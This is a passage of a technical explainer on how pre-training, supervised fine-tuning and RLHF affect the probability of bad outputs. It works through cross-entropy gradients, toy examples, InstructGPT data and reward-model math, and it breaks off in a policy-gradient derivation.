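# Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and why imitation alone does not single out bad outputs

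## The three training stages and the claim about them

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models, which developers usually train in three stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and computer code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues to train the model to predict text, but on a far smaller collection in which every text is a prompt followed by a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that people judge to be better.

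RLHF costs much more than SFT and can go wrong in more ways, so it needs a justification. The usual one, repeated in textbooks and course material, is that imitation only pushes a model towards good outputs and never away from bad ones. This claim is ambiguous, although it sounds obvious, and seeing the ambiguity requires understanding what each stage does to the model's probabilities.

### Tokens and probabilities

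Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Given some text, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its fixed vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To take invented figures, after the words "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.01, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes again.

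The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Every factor is below one, so even an excellent response has a small probability if it is long. For example, a response of forty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1.5 percent. "Making bad outputs less likely" is therefore about how the small probabilities of a great many responses compare with one another.

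### Pre-training

In pre-training, a program runs through existing text and checks, at every position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell_t = -\log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.6 costs 0.51, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The program then changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of text. Added up over a document, the losses come to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. Minimising the loss is the same thing as making the training text as likely as possible.

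The only probability in the formula is that of the token that came next, which is probably where the intuition that this sort of training is "purely positive" comes from. The loss also does not depend on the quality of the text, so a false sentence on a web page counts exactly as much as a true one of the same length.

The result is the base model. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) explains that a base model asked to name the capital of France may simply produce more questions of the same kind, about Germany and then Italy. That is a reasonable prediction, because many web pages are lists of quiz questions.

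In a real, messier example from the same book, Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and eventually facts about the calendar of 2009. The output included the correct answer, but in a form few users would want.

Pre-training uses most of the text that a model is trained on. Developers often use 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1* in the course that accompanies the book.

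### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT starts from the base model and a set of demonstrations, that is, prompts paired with responses that someone has chosen as good examples. For the French question the demonstration could be "The capital of France is Paris." The loss for a demonstrated response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the pre-training loss again, added up over the response. Training raises the probability of "The" as the first token after the question, then of "capital" after "The", and so on to the full stop. After thousands of such pairs on all sorts of subjects, the model answers questions that appear in none of them.

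Pre-training and SFT use the same form of loss, but they differ in more than their data. In SFT, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model is trained to answer questions, not to ask them. They also use smaller batches and a lower learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert reports a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT. None of these differences adds bad responses to the training data or a term for them to the loss, so the two stages can be treated together when considering how imitation affects bad outputs.

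BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, lists polite refusals of harmful requests among the demonstrations that developers use in SFT. These refusals teach the model something about what to avoid, in a sense, but they do so as good responses to imitate. The training set doesn't include the harmful answers they replace.

### Learning from judgements

RLHF needs people who can tell a better answer from a worse one, which is often much easier than writing the better one. Suppose the fine-tuned model, asked four times for the capital of France, produces "The capital of France is Paris.", "Paris.", "The capital of France is Lyon." and a friendly remark about how many famous cities France has. A labeller ranks the full sentence about Paris first, the single word second, the remark third and Lyon last. This ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, each with a chosen and a rejected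 response.

Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on many such comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one. Developers use a reward model because it can also score responses no labeller has seen.

The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Researchers call this on-policy training because the responses come from the current model rather than a fixed set of texts. A second term in the objective, the KL penalty, grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after SFT. Without this penalty, training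 tends to push the model toward odd responses that the reward model overrates.

If the reward model has learned what the labellers cared about, it should give "Lyon" a low score whenever the language model produces it. SFT has no step that marks the model's own wrong answers as wrong.

### InstructGPT

The standard three-stage pattern comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain the reason for the project in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They call the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

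They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and collected three sets of prompts.

| Dataset | Training prompts | Where the prompts came from | What the labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 from labellers, 1,430 from customers | A written answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 from labellers, 26,584 from customers | A ranking of 4 to 9 model responses |
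| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers only | Nothing |

The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for labeller-written prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, or roughly 620,000 tokens in all, including the validation set. That is tiny compared with any pre-training corpus. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons each, so the 33,207 ranked prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million chosen-and-rejected pairs. The reinforcement-learning prompts had no human labels, so the reward model provided the only scores in that step.

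In the SFT run, Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations was already getting worse, the usual sign that a model has begun to memorise its examples. Yet further passes kept improving both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings. So, at least in this run, neither the cross-entropy loss on good answers nor the quality of the model's own answers could be inferred from the other.

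"Bad" here means that these labellers judged a response worse than some other response. Any two labellers agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. A reward model trained on their judgements predicted them about 72 percent of the time, which is about the best that could be expected given that level of agreement. The labellers also prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and Ouyang and colleagues reversed that order only for the final evaluations. A rejected response in the training data may therefore be entirely acceptable, but slightly less useful than the one the labellers preferred.

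Ouyang and colleagues note that the comparison and reinforcement-learning steps can be repeated, with new comparisons of the newest model's outputs. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models that had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

### What the stages look like in 2026

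Few developers would now say the InstructGPT recipe describes their whole process. The term "post-training" now covers everything after pre-training, and RLHF is one part of it. Lambert traces this change through a few openly documented models in the September 2026 edition.

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million SFT examples, most of them written by other language models, and about a million preference pairs. It then added a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. In this method, an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, replaces the reward model. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025, made this kind of training central. Its training began with a modest set of worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the gains stopped. Rejection sampling, in which developers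 generate many responses and keep the best for the model to imitate, then produced about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT. The last stage was a mixed round of reinforcement learning.

By 2026 several developers had moved to training specialist models. They begin with general SFT, then branch off a model for each domain and give it heavy reinforcement learning. They then merge the skills by distillation, training a single final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on responses it has written itself. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a technical report on the method. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each combined more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 combined nine. The practice is far from universal, and the companies behind the best-known assistants have not published full details of their training methods.

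Much of the feedback still called human feedback now comes from AI models, as Lambert remarks in the lecture.

The claim about imitation depends on whether a bad response enters training labeled as bad, not on whether a person, a model or a computer program judged it. In rejection sampling, a judge discards the bad responses and the model trains only on the rest. This makes rejection sampling hard to classify as either imitation or feedback, and useful for testing the claim.

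### The claim

Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing, argued that supervised learning "allows only positive feedback" because it consists of questions with their correct answers, while reinforcement learning also lets the model try an answer and find out that it is wrong. Goldberg supported this with an argument from learning theory and called negative feedback "much more powerful". Lambert similarly writes that RLHF "also shows a model which types of responses it should avoid". According to BlueDot's course material, SFT shows a model what to do, while RLHF shows it "both what to do and what not to do".

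Each of these explanations of why RLHF helps appears alongside others. Goldberg thought a different argument, about models that make up facts, might matter even more. BlueDot adds the cost of collecting good demonstrations. Lambert points out that RLHF works on whole responses, while SFT works token by token, and that RLHF uses judgments of which of two responses is better, while SFT prescribes a particular one. The model also trains on its own responses in RLHF and on someone else's in SFT. The two stages therefore differ in at least four ways, so an improvement from RLHF does not show that the negative feedback caused it. Lambert concedes that it is still hard to say what RLHF offers a model.

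Goldberg also uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any method with an external scoring function, whatever the algorithm. This is sensible here because the claim is about the kind of information that reaches the model, and arguing over algorithms would obscure that.

### Two readings

To see what "only positive" means, suppose the training set contains the demonstration "The capital of France is Paris." It does not contain the response "Paris.", which is fine, or "The capital of France is Lyon.", which is false.

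The *no-push* reading is that training on the demonstration makes the demonstrated answer more likely without pushing down the probability of the false one. On this reading, bad outputs stay about as likely as they were, or become less likely only by accident. This is the natural way to read phrases like "only positive feedback", and probably how most people understand them.

On the other reading, the *blind-push* reading, imitation does push down the probability of the false answer, but it also pushes down the probability of "Paris." because neither is the text in the training set. Imitation therefore does not separate bad responses from good ones that are missing from the training set.

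The proponents themselves supply the best evidence that the two need separating, since both appear in the same short texts. Goldberg describes a separate worry about imitation, that "we 'punish' the model for even slight deviations from our prescribed text", including valid ones. BlueDot likewise warns that SFT could penalise correct responses that differ from the example, a few lines before it credits RLHF with adding the negative signal. If SFT penalises correct alternatives, it exerts some downward force, so the no-push reading cannot be entirely right. Perhaps neither Goldberg nor BlueDot intended that reading. "Feedback" can mean a verdict on a particular answer, and SFT does contain no verdicts on wrong answers. But that describes the information SFT provides, and it does not follow that training leaves the probability of wrong answers unchanged.

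Measuring the probability of the Lyon answer before and after SFT could distinguish the two readings. That probability should stay roughly the same on the no-push reading but fall on the blind-push reading, along with the probability of the one-word answer. Knowing that probabilities sum to one doesn't help decide between the readings, because it implies only that some responses must lose probability when the demonstrated answer gains it, not which ones or how much.

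Responses are strings of tokens, and the Lyon answer has the same first five words as the demonstration, differing only at the sixth. Training on the demonstration may therefore affect the whole false sentence differently from the token "Lyon" at that position, because it also makes the sentence's opening more likely. Both readings are usually stated without this distinction.

Which view is right affects how a developer can reduce wrong answers. If training on demonstrations does not make wrong answers less likely, better demonstrations only add good answers, and the developer needs an explicit penalty for wrong ones. If it makes every answer that nobody wrote down less likely, demonstrations already suppress wrong answers, but they suppress good ones too, and comparisons are useful because they distinguish between the two.

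## What the imitation loss does to bad outputs

The cross-entropy loss at one position contains only the probability of the demonstrated token, but that probability depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Lowering the loss can therefore change all of these logits. A short calculation gives the size of the change for each token and rules out the simplest version of the claim that the imitation loss does not push down bad outputs.

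### The gradient on the logits

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, and let $a$ be the token that the demonstration contains at this position. The softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, is

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

and putting it into the loss gives

$$\ell = -\log p_a = -z_a + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The gradient is the set of slopes of this loss, one for each logit. The term $-z_a$ contributes $-1$ to the slope for the demonstrated token and nothing to the others. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$ to the slope for every token, and that fraction is just $p_v$. So

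$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a} = p_a - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad (v \neq a)$$

Training moves each logit against its slope. The demonstrated token's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_a$, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to that token's probability. Since the probabilities sum to one, the decreases add up to the increase. In the previous section's invented figures, "Paris" had a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.01, so a demonstration of "Paris" raises its logit by 0.4 units and lowers that of "Lyon" by 0.01. The remaining 0.39 units of decrease are spread over thousands of other tokens.

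The result is standard. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) uses it to design a training method that favours novel words, and *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) derives it to explain why fine-tuning a model on one fact disturbs others.

Imitation therefore pushes down the logits of wrong tokens at every position of every demonstration, but the size of the push doesn't depend on whether a token is wrong. A synonym of the demonstrated word and a lie get equal pushes if they have equal probabilities. The push also weakens as a token becomes less likely, so a harmful token with a probability of one in ten thousand gets a push of only 0.0001.

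### One step on four responses

Suppose a model can give only four responses to a factual question, each with its own logit. Response A is the correct answer from the demonstration, B is a valid paraphrase of it, C is a confident error, and D is "I don't know". One imitation step of size 1 on A changes each logit by the amount in the third column, and the softmax then gives the new probabilities.

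| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.40 | +0.60 | 0.605 | +51% |
| B, valid paraphrase | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.136 | −32% |
| C, confident error | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.184 | −39% |
| D, "I don't know" | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.075 | −25% |

The error, C, loses the most because it was the most likely alternative, not because it is wrong. If the paraphrase had started at a probability of 0.30 and the error at 0.20, the paraphrase would have lost 39 percent and the error 32 percent.

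D's probability falls by a quarter, although its logit hardly changes. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of that fall comes from the drop in D's logit, and the rest comes from A's rise, which lowers the probability of every other output. A second training step on A brings the four probabilities to 0.724, 0.096, 0.124 and 0.056. With enough repetitions, A's probability approaches 1, and the probabilities of the paraphrase and the error both approach 0.

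This example fits the blind-push reading, but it uses only one demonstration. Suppose that for this question, or for questions the model treats alike, 70 percent of demonstrations contain A and 30 percent contain B. The average gradient on each logit is then the model's probability for that response minus the response's share of the data. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives this general form for cross-entropy towards any target distribution. One step on the average gradient moves the probabilities from 0.40, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.503, 0.206, 0.207 and 0.084. The paraphrase now gains slightly, while the error loses almost a third of its probability.

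A large and varied set of demonstrations can keep the loss from suppressing good alternatives, because each is the target at some point, while an error that never appears in the data never is. Imitation therefore separates responses people wrote from responses they didn't, and this matches the split between good and bad only as far as the data cover the good responses and leave out the bad ones. SFT datasets usually have one response per prompt, so support for a valid paraphrase has to come from demonstrations for other prompts.

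### Whether there is a "direct penalty"

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) give a well-known statement of the opposite view in *ORPO*, which introduced a training method that supplements the SFT loss with a penalty for rejected responses. They argue that cross-entropy alone gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer ...". The loss sums over the vocabulary, multiplying the logarithm of each token's probability by 1 for the demonstrated token and by 0 for the others, so on this argument everything about the other tokens drops out.

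The terms for the other tokens drop out of the formula as written, but their logits still receive a gradient. The probability of the demonstrated token has every other logit in its denominator, and the slope of the loss for each of those logits is $p_v$, which is never zero. Hong and colleagues' sentence is therefore wrong as a statement about logits. Their further claim that cross-entropy has no mechanism for penalising *rejected* responses is more defensible, because the loss doesn't depend on whether anybody rejected anything.

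In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe cross-entropy in a way that reconciles the two positions. They rewrite it as a policy gradient, the basic calculation of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples a token, receives a reward for it, and becomes more likely to produce that token if the reward is high. To match the gradient of ordinary next-token training, the reward must be $1/p_a$ for the demonstrated token, where $p_a$ is the probability the model gives that token, and exactly 0 for every other token. On this account, wrong tokens are not penalized. They lose probability because the demonstrated token gains it and the total must stay at one.

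Whether a reward of zero counts as "no penalty" is partly a matter of convention. Subtracting the same constant from every reward in a policy gradient doesn't change the average gradient, and practitioners routinely do this to reduce noise. Subtracting 1 here changes the demonstrated token's reward from $1/p_a$ to $1/p_a - 1$ and every other token's reward from 0 to $-1$. Imitation then appears to penalize every token except the demonstrated one, even though the average gradient is the same.

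Imitation gives the same reward to every token the demonstrator didn't use, whether that token is wrong or good, and no choice of constant changes this. This lack of distinction describes the problem with imitation better than the absence of a penalty does. Comparisons supply the distinction because they rank responses that the model might give.

### How a bad answer can become more likely

In the first example, each response had its own logit and the correct answer started out as the most probable. Without these two conditions, imitating a good answer can make a bad one more probable.

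This can happen when responses share a beginning, as the Paris and Lyon sentences share their first five words. Suppose that before training the model begins 20 percent of its replies with those five words and continues with "Lyon" in 5 percent of those cases, so that 1 percent of replies are the false sentence (ignoring the full stop). Training might raise the beginning to 60 percent and lower "Lyon" to 3 percent, so that the false sentence makes up 1.8 percent of replies. Training then has made the token "Lyon" less likely after those five words, in line with the gradient, but the whole false sentence nearly twice as likely.

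Something similar happens when kinds of response share features. Suppose a base model continues a prompt with web-style text, such as more quiz questions, 90 percent of the time, and gives good assistant-style answers 5 percent of the time and bad ones 5 percent. Each kind of response has its own adjustable weight. Good and bad answers also share a weight for the features they have in common, such as addressing the user, staying on the subject and stopping at the end. The logit of either kind of answer is its own weight plus the shared one.

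One imitation step of size 1 on the good answer raises that answer's own weight by 0.95 and lowers the bad answer's by 0.05. The common weight changes by the sum of the two, so it rises by 0.90. The bad answer's logit therefore rises by 0.85 in total, although the push on that logit was downward, while the web-style logit falls by 0.90. The table shows the probabilities over two steps, alongside those of a model that has no common weight.

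| | Web-style text | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After one step | 45.7% | 39.7% | 14.6% |
| After two steps | 17.7% | 70.1% | 12.2% |
| One step, no common weight | 67.4% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Two steps, no common weight | 36.8% | 54.6% | 8.6% |

The probability of a bad answer almost triples in the first step and then declines. The first step mostly teaches the model to answer at all, which makes bad answers more likely too. By the second step, web-style text has lost half of its share, so good and bad answers have less probability to gain from it. The bad answer's logit still rises by 0.31, but the good answer's rises by 1.06, so probability now shifts from the bad answer to the good one. The bad answer's probability keeps falling with further steps, and on the seventh it drops below its initial 5 percent.

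Good answers become more common relative to bad ones throughout training. The two start out equally common, but there are 2.7 good answers for every bad one after one step and 5.7 after two. The probability of bad answers also rises in the first step, so someone who looked only at that probability would conclude that training had encouraged bad answers, even though the ratio suggests the opposite.

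The last two rows of the table show that bad answers can gain even without a common weight. For a small step of size $\eta$ with separate logits, the change in the log-probability of an alternative is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \eta \left( \sum_u p_u^2 - p_a - p_v \right)$$

The sum of the squares can't exceed the largest probability. If the demonstrated response is already the most likely one, the expression is negative and every alternative loses probability, as in the first example. But if another response dominates, the sum of squares is large, and an unlikely alternative can gain. When web-style text has 90 percent of the probability, the update lowers it so much that the probability it loses is spread across all the other responses, including the bad ones. One would expect this early in SFT, when the base model's tendencies still dominate.

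In real models, responses share billions of parameters, and a matrix replaces the single shared weight. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a formula by Ren and Sutherland that splits the effect of one training step on any other prediction into three factors: the gradient on the logits derived above, how much the trained prediction and the other one depend on the same parameters, and the effect of the softmax. In the shared-weight example, the second factor is a small table in which good and bad answers have an overlap of 1 with each other and 0 with web-style text. The loss always pushes a bad answer in the same direction, but a large enough overlap with the demonstration can outweigh that push.

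Hong and colleagues measured a rise in the probability of rejected responses in a small model and attributed it to the missing penalty. In the example, the probability rises even though the downward push is fully in place, so a rise alone can't show that the push is absent.

Jeong and colleagues provide some evidence of how severe these side effects can be. They studied knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model by training it a little more. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 3,000 counterfactual statements with ordinary cross-entropy, changing a single matrix of parameters. The edited model correctly predicted 99.8 percent of the tokens in the new answers, but on prompts unrelated to the edits, it kept only 1.9 percent of its earlier predictions.

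The paper's own method adds terms that preserve the relative probabilities of the non-target tokens and the predictions within the prompt, and it stops raising the target token's probability at 85 percent. It was about as reliable as ordinary cross-entropy on the new answers and kept 44.8 percent of the unrelated predictions, but its edits carried over less well to rephrased questions (47 percent against 56). On another set of 3,000 edits, ordinary cross-entropy did much less damage, keeping 51 percent of the unrelated predictions.

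The experiment makes twenty-five passes over thousands of false statements and concentrates the updates in one matrix. This is much more extreme than normal SFT, and the method changes three things at once. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fit its targets almost perfectly while the loss leaves the rest of its behavior unconstrained.

### What perfect imitation would produce

These examples concern single steps. One can also ask where training would end up, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a demonstrator gives response $y$ to a certain prompt, and $p(y)$ the probability that the model does. The average loss is

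$$-\sum_y q(y) \log p(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the demonstrations, which measures how unpredictable they are and doesn't depend on the model. The remainder is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrators' and positive otherwise. Researchers call it "forward" because it averages over responses from the data rather than from the model.

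The best possible imitator therefore copies the demonstrators, including their flaws. If 3 percent of them get a date wrong, the loss is lowest for a model that gets the date wrong 3 percent of the time. A model that made the mistake only 1 percent of the time would have a loss 0.013 nats higher. (All losses here are in nats because they use natural logarithms.) *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes among its reasons for moving beyond imitation that the objective rewards a model for putting probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) repeats the point.

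A different problem concerns outputs that no demonstrator would ever give. Suppose a model copies the demonstrators perfectly 99 percent of the time and produces something else entirely in the remaining 1 percent. Every demonstrated response then has 0.99 times its proper probability, and the loss rises by

$$-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01 \text{ nats}$$

per response. The calculation has no place for what the something else is. One percent of gibberish costs 0.01 nats, and so does one percent of harmless answers in an unusual style or one percent of instructions for making a nerve agent.

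Suppose that at some point in a response, demonstrators use one synonym 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A model that uses them equally often incurs 0.020 nats of extra loss there, about twice as much as in the nerve agent example. This shows why, as Stiennon and colleagues remarked, likelihood does not separate important errors from unimportant ones.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives a more extreme example from image modelling. If a model outputs pure noise 99 percent of the time and samples from an excellent model the rest of the time, its log-likelihood per image is at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, lower than the excellent model's. By comparison, real models can differ by thousands of nats on 32-by-32-pixel images. The difference is also small for long texts, since 4.61 nats spread over a 500-token response is less than 0.01 nats per token.

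At its optimum, imitation still gives zero probability to any kind of output that demonstrators never produce. By the formula above, a model whose forward KL is below 0.01 nats produces such outputs less than 1 percent of the time. But the loss penalizes dangerous and clumsy outputs equally, even though a developer might want the dangerous ones to be a thousand times rarer. A limited model trained on limited data will improve most where the loss is largest, which is mostly on common words and style.

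### Errors on the model's own text

The 1 percent leak was per response. If the model instead has a 1 percent chance of going astray at every token, the extra loss is still only 0.01 nats per token, but 63 percent of its 100-token responses go astray at least once. After that, the rest of the response depends on predictions that the SFT loss never measures.

During SFT, the model predicts each token only from the demonstrator's preceding tokens. Unless the data include someone correcting a mistake, they won't contain "The capital of France is Lyon", so the loss has no term for what should come next. When the model writes for a user, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. After writing "Lyon", it may add a sentence about the city's role in French government, because that is a plausible continuation. This mismatch between training and use is usually called exposure bias.

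Robotics researchers had already met the problem. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees the middle of the road almost all the time. If it drifts towards the verge it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, steers worse, and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way until the total grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

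$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the imitator, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The imitator differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert would reach. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and may affect up to $T$ steps, which gives $T \times T \times \epsilon$.

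This is an upper limit, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. An error rate of 0.1 percent on correct inputs leads to an expected 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and about 284 over 1,000 steps. Independent errors at the same rate would give 0.1 and 1, respectively.

Many explanations of why language models need more than imitation rest on this quadratic bound, which later theory has weakened. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, pointed out that the bound comes from counting errors step by step, whereas cross-entropy summed over a demonstration fits the whole sequence. They proved that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations an imitator needs doesn't grow with the length of the task, provided the total reward stays within a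 fixed range. The main condition is that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate. Results for language generation with small transformers were mostly consistent with this.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's responses and the expert's. The distance is at most $2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. By definition, this distance is at least the probability the imitator gives to outputs the expert never produces. The theorem therefore also limits the probability of bad outputs that the expert never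 produces, and this bound halves whenever the number of demonstrations doubles, however long the responses are.

But the guarantee fails when no setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly, which is the case Rohatgi and colleagues examined. Even if the best available model is close to the expert, next-token training may pick one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows with the length of the response. They also proved that any objective with a separate term for each token has the same weakness in the worst case. A language model of finite size presumably can't reproduce every web author exactly, so this case seems the realistic one. These worst-case theorems don't establish how large the effect is in a modern model, which has to be measured.

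Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy for compounding errors, called DAgger, in 2010. The imitator performs the task itself, the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the imitator trains on the enlarged dataset. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on a 3D racing game and Super Mario Bros. When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the bound on how much worse the imitator performs than the expert grows only in proportion to the task length $T$.

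For a language model, the equivalent would be to show a labeller "The capital of France is Lyon" and ask for the best continuation, perhaps "sorry, I meant Paris." The imitation loss would still be computed only on good actions. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to train a model on text it has written itself, as RLHF does, but they are not in themselves a reason to tell it which of its responses were bad.

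## What comparisons and reinforcement learning do to bad outputs

Developers use comparisons in two main ways. In RLHF they first train a reward model on the comparisons, and in direct preference optimization (DPO) they train the language model on them directly. Both methods lower the probability of a response because it was rated poorly.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise contests. Each response has a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ is

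$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+} + e^{r^-}} = \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, judges are equally likely to prefer either one. If the scores differ by 1, judges prefer the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 percent of the time.

To fit the scores, developers make the recorded judgements as likely as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for a comparison in which $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

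$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r^+} = -\sigma(r^- - r^+), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r^-} = +\sigma(r^- - r^+)$$

The two slopes are equal and opposite, so each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down by the same amount. The push on each score is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.12 if the reward model already ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 2, and 0.88 if it ranks the pair incorrectly with the same gap.

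This loss is also a cross-entropy. It equals the imitation loss for a vocabulary with only two entries, the chosen response and the rejected one, with their scores as the logits. Unlike in imitation, the only alternative is a response that a labeller has read and liked less than the chosen one.

In practice, one reward model computes all the scores. Lambert describes it as usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a score. Training on one comparison therefore also changes the scores of similar responses, so the model can score text that no labeller has seen. The same flexibility makes it easy to overfit. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they scattered the comparisons for one prompt through the dataset, so they put them in a single batch and averaged their losses.

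A single comparison doesn't record how bad the rejected response is, so a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one get the same label. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to fix this by adding a margin to the loss that depended on the strength of the preference, but Llama 3's developers removed it because the improvement had diminished with scale. Severity can still affect the reward through how often labellers agree. If a share $q$ of them prefer one response, the loss is lowest when its reward exceeds the other's by $\log(q/(1-q))$, which is 0.4 when 60 percent agree and 4.6 when 99 percent do.

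The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the preference probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of −3 can't by itself mean that a response is bad. If every response that labellers saw for a prompt was harmful, the least harmful one still ranked highest.

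### The policy gradient and its baseline

The reinforcement-learning step adjusts the language model to raise its expected reward. Write $p(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ to a given prompt. The expected reward is $J = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)$, and since the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p(y) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y)$$

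The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling responses. The term $\nabla \log p(y)$ is the direction in which SFT would move the model if $y$ were a demonstration. The policy gradient is therefore the SFT update on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward, which can be negative.

The constant $b$ that developers subtract from the rewards for a prompt to reduce noise is called a baseline. It leaves the average gradient alone because

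$$\sum_y p(y)\, b\, \nabla \log p(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

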